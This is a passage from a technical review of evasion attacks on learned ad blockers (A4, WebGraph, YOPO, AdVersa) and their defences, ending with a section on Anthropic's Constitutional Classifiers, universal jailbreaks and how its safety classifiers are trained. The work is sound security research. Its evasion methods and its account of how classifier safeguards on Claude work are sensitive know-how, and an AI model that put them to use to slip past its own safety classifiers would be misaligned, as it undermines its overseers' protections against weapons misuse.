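| Gradient, one round | 33.02% | 24.76% | 32.42% |
| A4, up to 20 rounds | 81.18% | 65.74% | 58.62% |
| A4, surrogate trained on a third of the data | 73.06% | 55.91% | 53.78% |

The first row has zeros because plain PGD produced no valid pages to test, as in the 2020 test, not because AdGraph resisted the attack.

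With all 19 features, random changes succeeded about as often as one round guided by the gradient. The gradient made a clear difference only for changes to the address. Zhu and colleagues attribute A4's much higher rate to its repeated, guided search, and say that it is more than trial and error. But they did not run the random attack for 20 rounds. If each random attempt had an independent 33% chance, five attempts would succeed 86% of the time. The true figure would be lower because some requests are harder to disguise than others, so attempts aren't independent. Without that comparison, it's unclear how much of the improvement comes from the gradient and how much from measuring the page and trying again.

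Zhu and colleagues write in their abstract that A4 beats the "state-of-the-art attack" by 145.5%. A4 beat only the one-round versions by roughly that margin, and Zhu and colleagues built those versions themselves.

Iqbal and colleagues were partly right about structural features. A4 succeeded less often with the eleven structural features than with the eight that concern the address. But it still succeeded more than half the time, because an attacker can add new neighbours to an ad without rearranging the existing ones. Zhu and colleagues advise ad blocker designers to be wary of features like the total number of nodes, which attackers can manipulate and which reveal little about the request.

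An attacker who crawls the web at a different time from the blocker's developers won't have exactly the same training data. Training the surrogate on a third of the data lowered the success rate by only eight percentage points (last row of the table). However, that third came from the same crawl, so the test measures the effect of having less data but not the effect of having older or newer data.

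The main result has held up in an independent test. In *You Only Perturb Once*, Shin, Lee and colleagues ran A4 against their own reconstruction of AdGraph and measured a success rate of 80.83%.

### From 81% to all ad requests

A4's 81% success rate covers only requests written directly into the page's HTML file, the only kind it can handle. These make up about 60% of the ad requests that AdGraph detects. Scripts generate the rest while the page loads. If A4 gets none of those through, its success rate over all the ad requests AdGraph detects is about 49%.

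A4 is too slow to disguise ads that scripts request while a page loads. Computing one successful change took an average of 882 seconds, or almost 15 minutes, on a single processor core. A publisher can do this in advance for an ad that is already in the page's file, but not while a visitor waits. Each result also works for only one request, and most pages have several, so disguising them all takes even longer. The hidden elements that disguise one ad also raise the node count for every other ad on the page. Zhu and colleagues disguised one request at a time and left disguising several together for later work.

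A request with a changed address still reaches the advertiser's server, but the server may not recognise the address. Zhu and colleagues suggest that advertisers install a reverse proxy, a program that receives requests on the server's behalf and would translate each altered address back into the original. They note that some companies already use similar arrangements to evade filter lists, and that one projection put publishers' losses from ad blocking in 2020 at between $16 billion and $78 billion. Advertisers therefore have a motive to cooperate, but each one would have to agree on a translation scheme with the publishers that carry its ads.

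A publisher acting alone could still make the structural changes, which succeeded for 58.62% of the requests A4 could handle, or about 35% of all ad requests. Cooperation can matter even more when the publisher offers it. *WebGraph* (Siby, Iqbal and colleagues, 2021) found that random changes to addresses evaded AdGraph 9% of the time, but 97% of the time when publishers let advertisers use a subdomain of the publisher's site.

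Changing only the address may be more practical than the full attack. Zhu and colleagues have not built this version, but they think a script could make the change while the page loads, because it doesn't require adding elements to the page. That would also cover the requests that other scripts generate. If the success rate of 65.74% held for those requests, this simpler attack would get more ads through than the full one.

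### What the breakage study tested

To test whether A4 damages pages, Zhu and colleagues picked 100 successfully altered pages at random and asked four students to compare them with the originals. The students found no perceptible difference on 92 pages and minor breakage, mostly cosmetic, on the other 8. They found no crashes and no major breakage, which would stop visitors from doing what they came to do. Finding no major breakage in a sample of 100 is consistent, at the 95% confidence level, with a true rate of up to 3%.

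This is good evidence that adding hidden elements seldom spoils a page for visitors, but much weaker evidence that the ads still work. Zhu and colleagues took their method from Iqbal and colleagues, who designed it to test whether an ad blocker harms its users and deliberately ignored breakage that affected only the website's owner. That made sense for a blocker, but in A4 the owner is the attacker, and an ad that fails to load or isn't counted would defeat the purpose of the attack.

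The inspection could have missed broken ads and trackers. A student might have noticed an empty space where an ad had been, but the study counted only differences between the two versions of a page. Some time had passed between the crawl and the inspection, and some things no longer worked on either version, so an ad that had stopped loading on both would not have counted. Students could not see trackers at all. Zhu and colleagues also report no test in which an advertiser's server received an altered address, translated it and returned the right ad. Their claim that the altered requests still work rests on how they designed the changes.

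The added material also increased file sizes by 28% on average, with a median of 19%. Loading times rose by 19% on average but by only 2% at the median. The timings are noisy, since in some comparisons the altered pages loaded faster than the originals.

Software can detect A4's additions even though visitors don't see them. When Shin and colleagues ran A4 on people.com, it inserted 547 empty hidden paragraphs and added 128,849 "#" characters to one URL. They point out that a defender could easily filter out such repeated tags. Zhu and colleagues had suggested disguising the new elements by varying their type, text and position, but a URL that long would still stand out. Pierazzi and colleagues require attacks to be robust to preprocessing, and an attack that ordinary clean-up can undo doesn't meet that requirement.

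The study also didn't measure the attack's effect on the rest of the graph, an omission that Siby and colleagues criticised. Each hidden element changes the graph from which AdGraph computes the features of harmless images and scripts on the same page, so disguising an ad could cause AdGraph to block one of them. The students compared altered pages with their originals, but Zhu and colleagues don't say whether AdGraph was running. If it wasn't, the students could not have noticed that AdGraph would have blocked a menu or a video player on the altered page.

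## WebGraph and the features an advertiser cannot easily change

A4 relied on features that an advertiser or publisher can change without giving anything up, such as the length of a web address or the number of elements on a page. Siby and colleagues designed the ad blocker WebGraph to rely on behaviour that trackers need. A company that follows people across websites has to store an identifier in each visitor's browser, and it has to share that identifier to combine its records with another company's. WebGraph looks for these actions and ignores the text of web addresses.

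Malware researchers had already proposed something similar. *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* (2017) defines "conserved features" as those tied to a program's malicious function. Detectors trained on the assumption that attackers leave these features unchanged resisted real attacks considerably better. Standard statistical methods for selecting features did not identify the conserved ones.

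### How a publisher's help defeats AdGraph

Siby and colleagues first rebuilt AdGraph using a crawl of 10,000 websites. They then simulated a tracker that randomly changes the domains, subdomains and parameters (the data after the question mark) in its own web addresses. Only 8.72% of the altered requests got past AdGraph.

When the publisher let the tracker use a subdomain of its own site, the figure rose to 96.62%. On about half of the pages, every altered request got through. To set this up, a publisher only has to add a record to the domain name system, the internet's directory of server names, so that a name like metrics.example.com leads to the tracker's server. The browser then treats the tracker as part of the site. Siby and colleagues cite a measurement from October 2020 that found this practice, CNAME cloaking, on 9.98% of the 10,000 most popular sites.

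The publisher's help matters so much because AdGraph's three most informative features were the length of the address, whether the address was a subdomain of the site, and whether it belonged to a third party. A tracker working alone can change only the length, but it can change all three if the publisher gives it a subdomain.

### One cookie-sharing example

A cookie is a small piece of data that a website stores in the browser. The browser returns it only to the domain that set it, so two trackers can't normally read each other's cookies. They get around this with cookie syncing, in which one tracker puts its identifier into a URL that the browser then requests from the other.

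In an example from Siby and colleagues, a page contains a script from Tracker 1 and an iframe from Tracker 2. Tracker 2 already identifies the visitor as "user1".

1. Tracker 1's script adds an image to the page, with an address at Tracker 2. The browser requests the image and sends Tracker 2's cookie, "user1", with the request.
2. Tracker 2 answers with a redirect to an address at Tracker 1 that contains "user1".
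3. The browser follows the redirect. Tracker 1 returns a tiny image and sets its own cookie, "userA". Its server now knows that "userA" and "user1" are the same person.
4. Inside the iframe, Tracker 2's script reads its cookie and sends a request to Tracker 3 with "user1" in the address.

WebGraph records all of this in a graph like AdGraph's, with extra nodes for stored values and extra edges for the movement of information:

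| Event | Edge connects | Also in AdGraph? |
|---|---|---|
| Tracker 1's script creates the image | Script and page element | Yes |
| Tracker 2 redirects the browser to Tracker 1 | Two requests | No |
| Tracker 1 sets "userA" | Request and stored cookie | No |
| Tracker 2's script reads "user1" | Stored cookie and script | No |
| The same script contacts Tracker 3 | Script and request | Yes |
| "user1" travels to Tracker 1 and to Tracker 3 | Two requests | No |

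AdGraph's version puts the two trackers in separate graphs and does not show that they exchanged an identifier. WebGraph finds the exchange by searching addresses for stored values. It also recognises values that have been encoded in base64 or hashed with MD5 or SHA-1.

WebGraph then computes flow features for each request, such as the number of cookies it sets, its position in a chain of redirects, and its connections through shared identifiers. In Siby and colleagues' data, ads and trackers received a cookie value in a web address 589,218 times and other resources 89,564 times. Sharing cookie values this way is therefore a strong sign of tracking, but other resources account for 13% of the cases.

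### The price in accuracy

Address text is easy to change, but it helps a blocker classify requests when nobody has changed it. The table shows how each blocker performed with different sets of features. Precision is the share of blocked requests that the filter lists also label as ads or trackers, and recall is the share of those labelled requests that the blocker blocks.

| Blocker and features | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
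|---|---|---|---|
| AdGraph, structure and content | 92.33% | 88.91% | 92.14% |
| AdGraph, structure only | 80.22% | 71.85% | 82.44% |
| WebGraph, structure, flow and content | 94.32% | 92.24% | 94.14% |
| WebGraph, structure and flow | 86.93% | 80.57% | 90.01% |
| WebGraph, structure only | 82.62% | 75.67% | 85.09% |

The robust version of WebGraph uses only structure and flow features. Dropping content features lowers its accuracy by 7.39 percentage points, which more than doubles its error rate. Siby and colleagues report a loss of 4–9% across all measures, but precision falls by almost 12 points in their own results. About one in five of the requests this version blocks is not on the filter lists, compared with one in thirteen for the version with content features. Some of these requests may be for trackers that the lists missed, but others will be for parts of the page that visitors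 need.

Lim and colleagues, who built a competing blocker, retested WebGraph without content features on newer data. It reached 90.43% accuracy on one set of sites but only 81.33% on sites absent from its training data. AdGraph fell from 93.62% to 87.64%. WebGraph therefore lost more accuracy than AdGraph, even though one might expect the behaviour of trackers to carry over to new sites better than the wording of their addresses.

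### Random address changes against WebGraph

Siby and colleagues tried the same random address changes on WebGraph, again with the publisher's help, and 8.34% of the tracker's requests got through, compared with 96.62% for AdGraph. The 8.72% figure for AdGraph was for a tracker working alone. One tracking domain, mylivesignature.com, got all 560 of its resources past AdGraph and none past WebGraph.

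The rate isn't zero because WebGraph has to read addresses to find shared identifiers, and a changed parameter can hide one. Siby and colleagues made the changes in recorded data and did not test whether the tracking still worked, so it is unclear how many of these evasions a tracker could use. If a tracker replaces "user1" with a random value, WebGraph can no longer detect the identifier, but the company that was supposed to receive it doesn't get it either. On the other hand, changes chosen to evade WebGraph might succeed more often than random ones.

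AdGraph without content features should be immune to address changes, since it doesn't use addresses. So WebGraph resists these changes mainly because it leaves those features out. Its flow features recover part of the lost accuracy but give attackers a small opening.

### The greedy attack on the graph

The next attack changed the structure of the graph. On each page, Siby and colleagues acted as the third party with the most blocked resources, which had six on average. They assumed that this attacker could submit any number of altered pages to WebGraph and see all its classifications. Besides changing addresses, the attacker could add resources such as images and scripts, reroute a chain of redirects through several scripts, or encode identifiers in a form that WebGraph doesn't recognise.

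The search is greedy, which means that it takes the best single step each time without planning ahead. Each round goes like this:

1. The attacker tries each available change separately.
2. For each one, the attacker rebuilds the graph, recomputes the features and asks WebGraph to classify everything on the page again.
3. The attacker counts d, the number of its own blocked resources that now get through, and u, the number of previously unblocked resources on the page that WebGraph now blocks.
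4. The attacker keeps the change with the highest value of d − u and starts the next round from there.

Siby and colleagues ran this on 100 pages of up to 250 nodes until each graph had grown by 20%. On average, 52.48% of the attacker's blocked resources got through (the success rate), and WebGraph started to block 3.88% of previously unblocked resources (the collateral damage). On 13 pages, all of the attacker's blocked resources got through with no collateral damage. At 5% growth, the mean success rate was 38.6% and the mean collateral damage was 2.17%.

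These results probably understate what a capable attacker could do. The published procedure makes the best available change even when every option makes things worse, and the results are measured on the final page. On six pages the attack caused some damage and achieved no success, so the attacker would have done better to leave the page alone. A real attacker would keep the best version it found. The limit on growth is also stricter than A4's. Siby and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who accepts the damage and adds more can succeed more often.

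### Why one added node can block something else

Changing the length of an address affects only one request, but adding a node changes the total numbers of nodes and edges for every request on the page. Both totals are among WebGraph's five most informative features. If the attacker adds the node inside an existing element, that element and every element above it, up to the root of the page, gain a descendant. The new node also changes distances between nodes, and therefore the measures of how central each node is.

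Suppose one of WebGraph's decision trees tests whether the page has more than 200 nodes. If an advertiser adds the 201st, every request that reaches this test takes the other branch. The tree may then vote to allow the advertiser's image, but it may also vote to block the script that runs the publisher's menu. The advertiser can't compensate by changing other people's parts of the page, whereas someone who writes a prompt controls the whole prompt.

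Siby and colleagues describe one page in detail, where the tracker assets.wogaa.sg had twelve nodes and WebGraph blocked five. After 20% growth, three of those five got through, but WebGraph started to block seven other nodes, three of which also belonged to the tracker. It therefore still blocked five of the tracker's twelve nodes. The success rate for this page is 60% because it counts only the resources that got through. The mean success rate of 52.48% overstates the attacker's gain wherever this happened.

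### How much the damage deters an attacker

WebGraph blocked something new on 45 of the 100 pages, so the damage on those pages averaged about 8.6%. By the time Siby and colleagues inspected them, 24 no longer served the affected resources. Two reviewers compared the other 21 with and without the newly blocked resources and found major breakage on three and minor breakage on two. If the 24 pages that could not be compared were similar, the attack would noticeably break about 11 pages in 100.

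Whether this stops an attacker depends on who is harmed by the broken page and what the attacker wants. Only people who use the blocker would see the broken page, and they are also the only people the attack could expose to ads again. If they left, the publisher would lose readers and the advertiser would lose the chance to show them ads. But Siby and colleagues note that an attacker who wants to make people turn off their ad blockers might not mind the breakage.

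Siby and colleagues also tested a careless attacker, who tries to protect only its own resources. On 55 pages, WebGraph already blocked all of this attacker's resources, so it had none left to lose. On the other 45, it lost some of its own resources on just 8. To the researchers' surprise, its success rate was hardly better than the first attacker's. If concern for other people's resources had been holding the first attacker back, dropping that concern should have helped, so collateral damage in these tests was more a side effect of the attack than an obstacle to it.

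Collusion had a different effect here than on address changes. Siby and colleagues let the attacker add nodes anywhere on the page and try every possible change in each round, on 100 small pages of up to 50 nodes. With collusion, the attacker got more than half of its resources through on 63 pages, up from 60 without it, while the number of pages with damage fell from 18 to 9. Siby and colleagues call this an exhaustive search and point out that it still fell short of perfect success. However, it tested changes one at a time rather than in every combination, so a better sequence may exist.

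### Whether the features are costly to change

Siby and colleagues show that adding nodes has unpredictable side effects with both WebGraph and AdGraph. When the attacker could only add resources, it got more than half of them through on 30 pages against WebGraph and on 44 against AdGraph without content features. It also caused damage on 47 pages with WebGraph and 66 with AdGraph. Siby and colleagues conclude that neither system is clearly more robust to this attack.

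The evidence is weaker for the central claim, which concerns the flow features. Rerouting redirects and encoding identifiers worked better than adding nodes and caused less damage on the 67 pages where the attacker could use them. Siby and colleagues argue that these changes would take a lot of work in practice, because a tracker would have to redesign its system and coordinate with its partners, but they did not measure how much. In the cookie example, Tracker 2 could encrypt "user1" before passing it on if Tracker 1 could decrypt it. The two companies already have to cooperate to share identifiers, so agreeing on a key might not take much more work.

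Siby and colleagues regard this as a gap in what WebGraph records, not in its design. Following every piece of information through the browser would close much of the gap, but could make the browser 100 to 1,000 times slower. There is also a second gap, because a tracker that has to store identifiers can still store more of them. Shin and colleagues later changed several flow features by adding code to tracking scripts.

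The estimated difficulty of evasion also depends on how the blocker is used. Siby and colleagues intended to run WebGraph on their own machines, where it could process 10,000 sites in about 17 hours and produce new filter-list rules every day. Trackers would then have no copy to query, so the attack tests give them more access than they would have in practice. A tracker could still evade the rules by changing its addresses more than once a day, but Siby and colleagues expect the constant coordination with publishers to make this impractical.

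None of these estimates includes the attacker's income. *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (2022) proposes judging an attack by its profit, which is the gain from a successful evasion minus the cost of producing it. By that standard, an expensive change can still be worthwhile for a large advertising company.

Later studies suggest that trackers keep the behaviour WebGraph looks for but move it to the publisher's own domain or servers. *COOKIEGRAPH* (2022) found tracking cookies stored under the visited site's own name on 93.43% of the sites it tested. In server-side tracking, which *SoK* (2025) describes, the browser sends data to an address that the publisher controls, and the publisher's server forwards it to the tracker. The trackers' servers can then share identifiers where no blocker in the browser can detect them. Looking up who is behind the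 address may not identify the tracker. In *SST-Guard* (2026), about 21% of the domains used for server-side Google Analytics relied on CNAME cloaking and led to general cloud services instead of a known tracker.

Moving tracking out of the browser can make it less accurate. El fraihi and Amieur (2024) compared two ways Meta matches visits to people's profiles. The matches were always accurate with the Meta Pixel, which runs in the browser, but less than 65% of them were accurate with server-side tracking.

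## The YOPO attack: one perturbation for many web pages

A4 has to start again for every ad request. When Shin and colleagues ran it on 2,000 requests, it took an average of 13.91 minutes per request. Pages in their data made an average of 8.60 ad requests, so disguising all the ads on one page would take about two hours. At that rate, 10,000 pages would take more than two years on one machine.

Shin and colleagues' own attack, YOPO (*You Only Perturb Once*), instead computes a universal perturbation, a list of feature changes that the attacker applies to every ad request on every page, such as ten more nodes and a semicolon in the address. Tramèr and colleagues' universal perturbation was a mask that hid ads on any screenshot. The closest equivalent for language models is a universal jailbreak, one prompting strategy that works for many harmful questions. Computing YOPO's changes took 32.42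 seconds. That can't include crawling thousands of pages to collect data, but the attacker has to do this only once for each blocker.

### Copying a blocker from its verdicts

The attacker is an advertising company that works with publishers, so it can change the page, the ad's address and the ad's scripts. Shin and colleagues did not let it move ads to the publisher's domain, because that requires CNAME cloaking, which they say only 0.58% of the 300,000 most popular sites used in 2020.

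The attacker has to know which features the blocker uses, because YOPO computes the same ones. The attacker doesn't know the blocker's type of classifier or its training data, and sees only whether the blocker classifies a request as an ad. Shin and colleagues call this black-box access, but Lim and colleagues more accurately call it grey-box.

Shin and colleagues crawled 7,907 popular pages in December 2023. For each blocker they tested, they collected verdicts on 100,000 requests and used them to train a surrogate, a four-layer neural network. The surrogate's accuracy was 95% for AdGraph and 83–87% for the other blockers. The attack succeeded less than half the time when the surrogate was trained on fewer than 5,000 verdicts. A blocker that runs on the user's own device can't limit an attacker to fewer queries than that, though one on a server could.

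### Weighing evasion against cost

YOPO looks for the list of changes δ that minimises

F(δ) = −λ · (average loss on sample ads changed by δ) + δ · C

A high loss means the surrogate lets many ads through. The average covers 40,000 ad requests not used to train the surrogate. C contains a cost for each feature, and δ · C is the sum of the changes, each multiplied by its cost. The number λ sets how much evasion matters compared with cost. YOPO minimises F by projected gradient descent.

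The table shows some of the default costs.

| Change | How YOPO makes it | Cost per unit |
|---|---|---|
| More nodes on the page | Adds hidden elements | 0.1 |
| Longer address | Adds text after a # sign | 0.2 |
| Semicolon in the address | Adds it after a # sign | 1 |
| More cookie reads | Adds code to the ad's script | 2 |
| Different type of parent element | Wraps the ad's element in a new one | 3 |

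Adding 20 nodes therefore costs 2, the same as one more cookie read. Two of the researchers chose these values by judging how likely each change was to break the page or attract attention, but the researchers did not check them against measured breakage. An attacker with other priorities can substitute different costs. When Shin and colleagues multiplied the cost of address changes by ten, the success rate against AdGraph fell from 88–92% to 78–82%.

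YOPO also caps the change to each numerical feature at ε. If it calculates an increase of 25 nodes and ε is 10, it adds only 10. It can only increase some features, because reducing them would mean removing parts of the page.

A yes-or-no feature, such as whether an address contains a semicolon, can't change in small steps. YOPO therefore represents each one by a pair of numbers, one for "yes" and one for "no", which gradient descent can adjust gradually. It then converts the pair into probabilities and chooses the more likely value. If "yes" gets 0.98 and "no" gets 0.02 for the semicolon feature, every ad address will contain a semicolon, whether or not it had one before. Features with several categories work the same way, with one number for each category. The limit ε does not apply to any of these features.

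### Writing the changes into a page

To avoid conspicuous repetition like A4's, YOPO copies paragraphs and other plain elements already on the page and hides the copies. It lengthens addresses with pieces of other addresses from the same page. To change the features WebGraph derives from a tracker's behaviour, it adds code to the tracker's script, for example to read cookies more often.

On dezeen.com, one of the test pages, AdGraph normally blocks a Google script that places an ad at the top. YOPO wrapped the script in new elements, added hidden elements beside it, and added a # sign to the script's address, followed by a version number, a semicolon and a pair of dimensions. AdGraph then let the script through and the ad appeared. Browsers don't send the part of an address after the # sign, so Google's server received the same request as before. YOPO therefore doesn't need the translation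 program that A4 needs on the advertiser's server.

YOPO also shortens some addresses and removes advertising words from others. For these changes to work, the ad company's server has to recognise the new addresses. Removing advertising words was the most useful single change against WebGraph.

### How many ads got through

Shin and colleagues attacked AdGraph, WebGraph and two other learned blockers, AdFlush and PageGraph. AdFlush, released as a Chrome extension, uses 27 features chosen from 883 candidates. Some describe a script's code, such as how often certain sequences of three syntax elements occur in it. PageGraph combines an image classifier with a graph like AdGraph's, and blocks only images. Shin and colleagues left out the image classifier and extended PageGraph to other types of content, so their results don't show how well the original would resist the attack.

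The table gives the share of ad requests that got through, out of those that the blocker had caught before the attack.

| Blocker | ε = 5 | ε = 40 | Highest rate at any setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdGraph | 87.70% | 92.27% | 92.27% |
| WebGraph, with content features | 67.03% | 71.48% | 71.50% |
| AdFlush | 59.71% | 60.73% | 61.91% |
| PageGraph, without images | 82.42% | 85.53% | 85.81% |
| WebGraph, without content features | 22.47% | 27.99% | 28.06% |

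All the figures use the default costs except PageGraph's 85.81%, which comes from a run where changes to the address cost ten times as much. As with A4, the test covers only requests written into the page's file.

Raising the limit on changes to the numerical features from 5 to 40 made little difference, provided that YOPO could also set the yes-or-no features. A4 succeeded less often than YOPO against AdGraph, even though it often added hundreds of nodes. The comparison isn't quite fair, because YOPO may change 26 of AdGraph's features and A4 only 19, but it does show that an attacker doesn't need to tailor the changes to each ad.

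WebGraph appears twice because its robust version leaves out the content features. Shin and colleagues attribute WebGraph's advantage over AdGraph to its flow features, but in their results, leaving out content features makes a much bigger difference. They object that the robust version's loss of accuracy makes it less practical. Still, 28% is far above the 8.34% that Siby and colleagues measured with random changes to addresses. YOPO also changes the page's structure and some of the flow features, and it uses gradients to choose its changes.

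Shin and colleagues also disguised several ads on the same page, using 100 pages with at least five ad requests each. In the AdGraph test, the pages averaged 17 ad requests and 83–85% got through, so AdGraph would still block about three per page.

### Damage to the pages

To measure side effects, Shin and colleagues altered 100 pages for each of the four blockers. On 156 of these 400 pages, the blocker started to block something harmless. On average, the blockers newly blocked 1.5–3% of a page's harmless resources, depending on the blocker. The researchers opened the 156 pages without those resources and found that 14 had visible faults or had lost a function such as signing in.

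This is 3.5% of all 400 pages, but the researchers did not inspect the 244 pages without collateral damage, so the count excludes any faults that YOPO's changes caused there directly. Zhu and colleagues' study suggests that hidden elements rarely cause visible faults, but YOPO also wraps existing elements in new ones and edits scripts. The inspection did cover how the page looks to someone who uses the blocker, which A4's inspection had left unclear. It did not test whether the ads still loaded and earned money. Shin and colleagues show this for dezeen.com but give no count for the other pages.

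### Why the same changes work on so many ads

To find the cause, Shin and colleagues removed one change at a time from the list and measured how far the success rate fell. The yes-or-no features mattered most for three of the four blockers:

| Blocker | Most useful change | Fall in success without it |
|---|---|---|
| AdGraph | Mark the parent element as "async" | 19.87 points |
| WebGraph | Remove advertising words from the address | 23.44 points |
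| AdFlush | Repeat one sequence of syntax elements in the script | 9.41 points |
| PageGraph | Put a semicolon in the address | 12.64 points |

("Async" is an attribute that tells the browser not to wait for a script before it continues with the page.)

The researchers then searched their data for requests that already had the combination of yes-or-no values YOPO sets. Of these requests, 98.48% were harmless for AdGraph and 97.55% for WebGraph. A classifier trained on such data learns to treat the combination as a strong sign of a harmless request. An attacker can give any ad the same combination, because an ad's address can also contain a semicolon.

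This explanation is weaker for the other two blockers. The corresponding figures were 81.67% for AdFlush and 75.71% for PageGraph, but about 70% of all requests in the blockers' training data were harmless. PageGraph's combination is therefore only weak evidence of whether a request is an ad, yet YOPO evaded PageGraph more often than any other blocker except AdGraph. Changes to numerical features, such as the number of connections an element has, contributed more there.

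The type of classifier doesn't seem to matter much. All four targets were random forests, but the success rates hardly changed when Shin and colleagues repeated the attack on two other kinds of tree-based classifier, trained on the features of AdGraph, WebGraph and AdFlush. This supports the view that the weakness lies in the features and the training data.

### Defences that change the training data

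The standard defence against attacks of this kind is adversarial training, which adds altered examples with the correct label to the training data. Shin and colleagues added up to 60,000 ads altered by YOPO, retrained the blockers, and computed a new perturbation against each. The attack's success rate fell by less than ten percentage points for every blocker. The share of ads AdGraph caught also dropped from 85% to 70%. The researchers think adversarial training fails here because it suits small numerical changes, while YOPO flips features from 0 to 1.

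They had more success with two changes to the features. One was to set to zero, throughout the training data, the yes-or-no features that had helped the attack most, so that the blocker could not learn from them. This reduced the attack's success rate against AdGraph from 89.27% to 61.75% and lowered the blocker's accuracy by only half a percentage point.

The other change exploits the fact that attackers can add elements to a page more safely than they can remove them. Harmless requests came from elements without siblings more often than ads did (55% compared with 34%). Shin and colleagues exaggerated differences like this by giving small feature values to an additional 10% of the harmless examples. The retrained blocker associates small values more strongly with harmless content, so an attacker following its gradient would try to reduce them, which would often mean deleting parts of the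 page.

| Blocker | Success without defence | Yes-or-no features zeroed | Both changes | Accuracy before and after both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdGraph | 89.27% | 61.75% | 40.41% | 92.64% → 91.59% |
| WebGraph, with content features | 71.21% | 63.90% | 48.55% | 95.68% → 95.19% |
| AdFlush | 61.91% | 49.82% | 42.74% | 95.93% → 95.68% |
| PageGraph | 84.16% | 70.28% | 64.51% | 95.89% → 95.74% |

These figures are for ε = 10 and the default costs. How informative they are depends on whether the attacker adapted to the defence. Shin and colleagues say they computed a new perturbation after adversarial training. They imply that they also did so after changing the features, since they describe running YOPO against the new blockers and how the defence misdirects the attack's gradient. But the attacker kept the same method, costs and set of possible changes.

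An attacker who knew about the defence could do more. The exaggerated differences work partly by making the gradient hard to follow, and an attacker could avoid that problem by ignoring the gradient and trying permitted changes directly on the blocker. Some protection would probably remain, because adding elements is less useful against a classifier that treats high numbers as a sign of ads. Shin and colleagues did not test such a search, so the evasion rates against defended blockers are best read as lower limits on what an attacker could achieve. Even without it, two in five ads got past the best-defended blocker.

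### AdVersa and the dispute over YOPO's results

AdVersa, which Lim and colleagues presented in April 2026, is the newest learned blocker that researchers have tested against YOPO. It uses small language models to turn addresses and scripts into embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that have no meaning individually. It is hard to find an address or a working script that produces a given embedding, so AdVersa uses this inverse feature-mapping problem as a defence. When Lim and colleagues tried to find such a script, starting from one tracking script, they got unusable code. After they repaired the code by hand, AdVersa detected it again.

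YOPO got at most 23.64% of requests past AdVersa, or 24.66% if the attacker could change the embeddings of addresses directly. In both tests, Lim and colleagues assumed that attackers could not usefully change the embeddings of scripts. One failed attempt is weak evidence for this assumption, because an attacker doesn't have to work backwards from an embedding. The attacker could instead rewrite a script in many harmless ways and keep any version that gets through.

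Lim and colleagues also measured much lower success rates for YOPO against the older blockers than Shin and colleagues had reported. Its best result against AdFlush was 32.21%, about half the earlier figure. They blame the gap on errors in Shin and colleagues' copies of the blockers. The original AdFlush used a carefully tuned form of gradient boosting (trees trained one after another to correct earlier mistakes), while the copy was a random forest with default settings. The copy of WebGraph included content features.

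These differences don't explain the gap. Shin and colleagues had also attacked two gradient-boosting classifiers that used AdFlush's features, and succeeded 59–63% of the time. They had also tested WebGraph without content features, and their highest success rate, 28.06%, was below the 44.44% that Lim and colleagues found. Lim and colleagues' version of the attack also differs from the original, since they describe the default costs as equal for all features.

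Lim and colleagues' version of the attack appears to have searched poorly. With default costs, it got 9.41% of requests past AdVersa at ε = 5 but only 1.14% at ε = 10. A higher limit permits every change that a lower one does, so a thorough search would do at least as well with it. AdVersa may well be harder to evade than its predecessors, since they were all attacked in the same way, but its true evasion rate could be well above 24%.

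### Learned ad blocking in shipped browsers

AdVersa is also more accurate than the older blockers, at 98.79% on its main test set and 94.38% on websites that were not in its training data. Web pages change quickly, and within two months the error rates of AdGraph, WebGraph and AdFlush rose by 23–69%, while AdVersa's rose by less than 2%. Pages still load more slowly with AdVersa than with Adblock Plus, which uses filter lists. The median load time was 3.64 seconds without a blocker, 3.55 with AdVersa, 5.75 with AdFlush and 2.71 with Adblock Plus.

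Browsers still rely mainly on lists. According to *SoK*, Vekaria and colleagues' review of web tracking, Firefox and Edge block trackers named on the company Disconnect's list, and Chrome has no built-in list. Safari is an exception because it combines its list with an on-device classifier. Brave also records a graph of each page's behaviour, which it uses to judge scripts, according to the review. This recorder is called PageGraph too, but Shin and colleagues attacked a classifier they had trained themselves on its graphs. Brave's ad-blocking engine ships with roughly 100,000 filter rules.

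Browser makers kept adopting list-based blocking in 2026. Firefox 149, released in March, included Brave's ad-blocking engine as an experiment. The engine was off by default and came without filter lists, according to Shivan Kaul Sahib, who works on it at Brave, in *Firefox browser has started shipping Brave's adblock-rust engine*. In July, DuckDuckGo's browser began blocking YouTube ads with uBlock Origin's lists, according to Gizchina's *This Browser Now Blocks YouTube Ads for Free* (2026). Vivaldi 8.3 lets users load any filter list from a web address, according to Rijo (2026) in *Vivaldi 8.3 blocks ads and trackers at three strengths*.

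Chrome's current rules for extensions, Manifest V3, make it harder for an extension to decide about each request as it happens, as a learned blocker must. They favour blocking rules that the extension supplies in advance. Tech Times' *Google Kills uBlock Origin in Chrome June 30* (2026) reported that Chrome 150 would remove the last setting that let users keep older extensions. AdFlush works around the limits by sending requests through an outside service, which could record a user's browsing. AdVersa needs a separate program on the user's computer.

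Rieder and colleagues reviewed 59 tracker detectors in a paper also called *SoK*. They found that few people use learned detectors and that most studies since 2022 do not define an attacker. They also found no study of attacks on these detectors in live use, so it is unknown how much effort real trackers would put into evading them.

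## Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Unlike most learned ad blockers, Anthropic's safety classifiers are in everyday use, screening real conversations with Claude. They are mainly meant to stop Claude from helping anyone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic has offered hundreds of people money to get past them.

Anthropic worries most about universal jailbreaks, which work on most harmful questions in a domain. Making a weapon takes many steps, and a person without training would need detailed, correct answers about nearly all of them, so a jailbreak that worked on only one question wouldn't help them much.

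### Training classifiers from written rules

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) described the first version in *Constitutional Classifiers*. They began with a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language about what to block and allow. The chemistry rules, for example, allow Claude to explain high-school chemistry but not to help someone purify restricted chemicals.

A helpful-only language model, which has had no training to refuse harmful requests, then turned the rules into training data by writing questions in every category and answering them. The researchers translated and reworded these examples and applied known jailbreaks to them, so that the classifiers would also learn from disguised versions. They added harmless questions and answers from contractors to keep false alarms down. If a new threat appears, Anthropic can edit the rules and generate new data.

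The system had two classifiers, both fine-tuned language models. The input classifier read the prompt, and the output classifier read only the answer, while Claude was producing it. After each token (a word or part of a word), the output classifier estimated the probability that the complete answer would be harmful, and it stopped the answer if the estimate passed a threshold.

A stopped answer can't resume, so one false alarm is enough to spoil it. The training took this into account by using the highest estimate so far:

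p(t) = max( σ(z₁), …, σ(z_t) )

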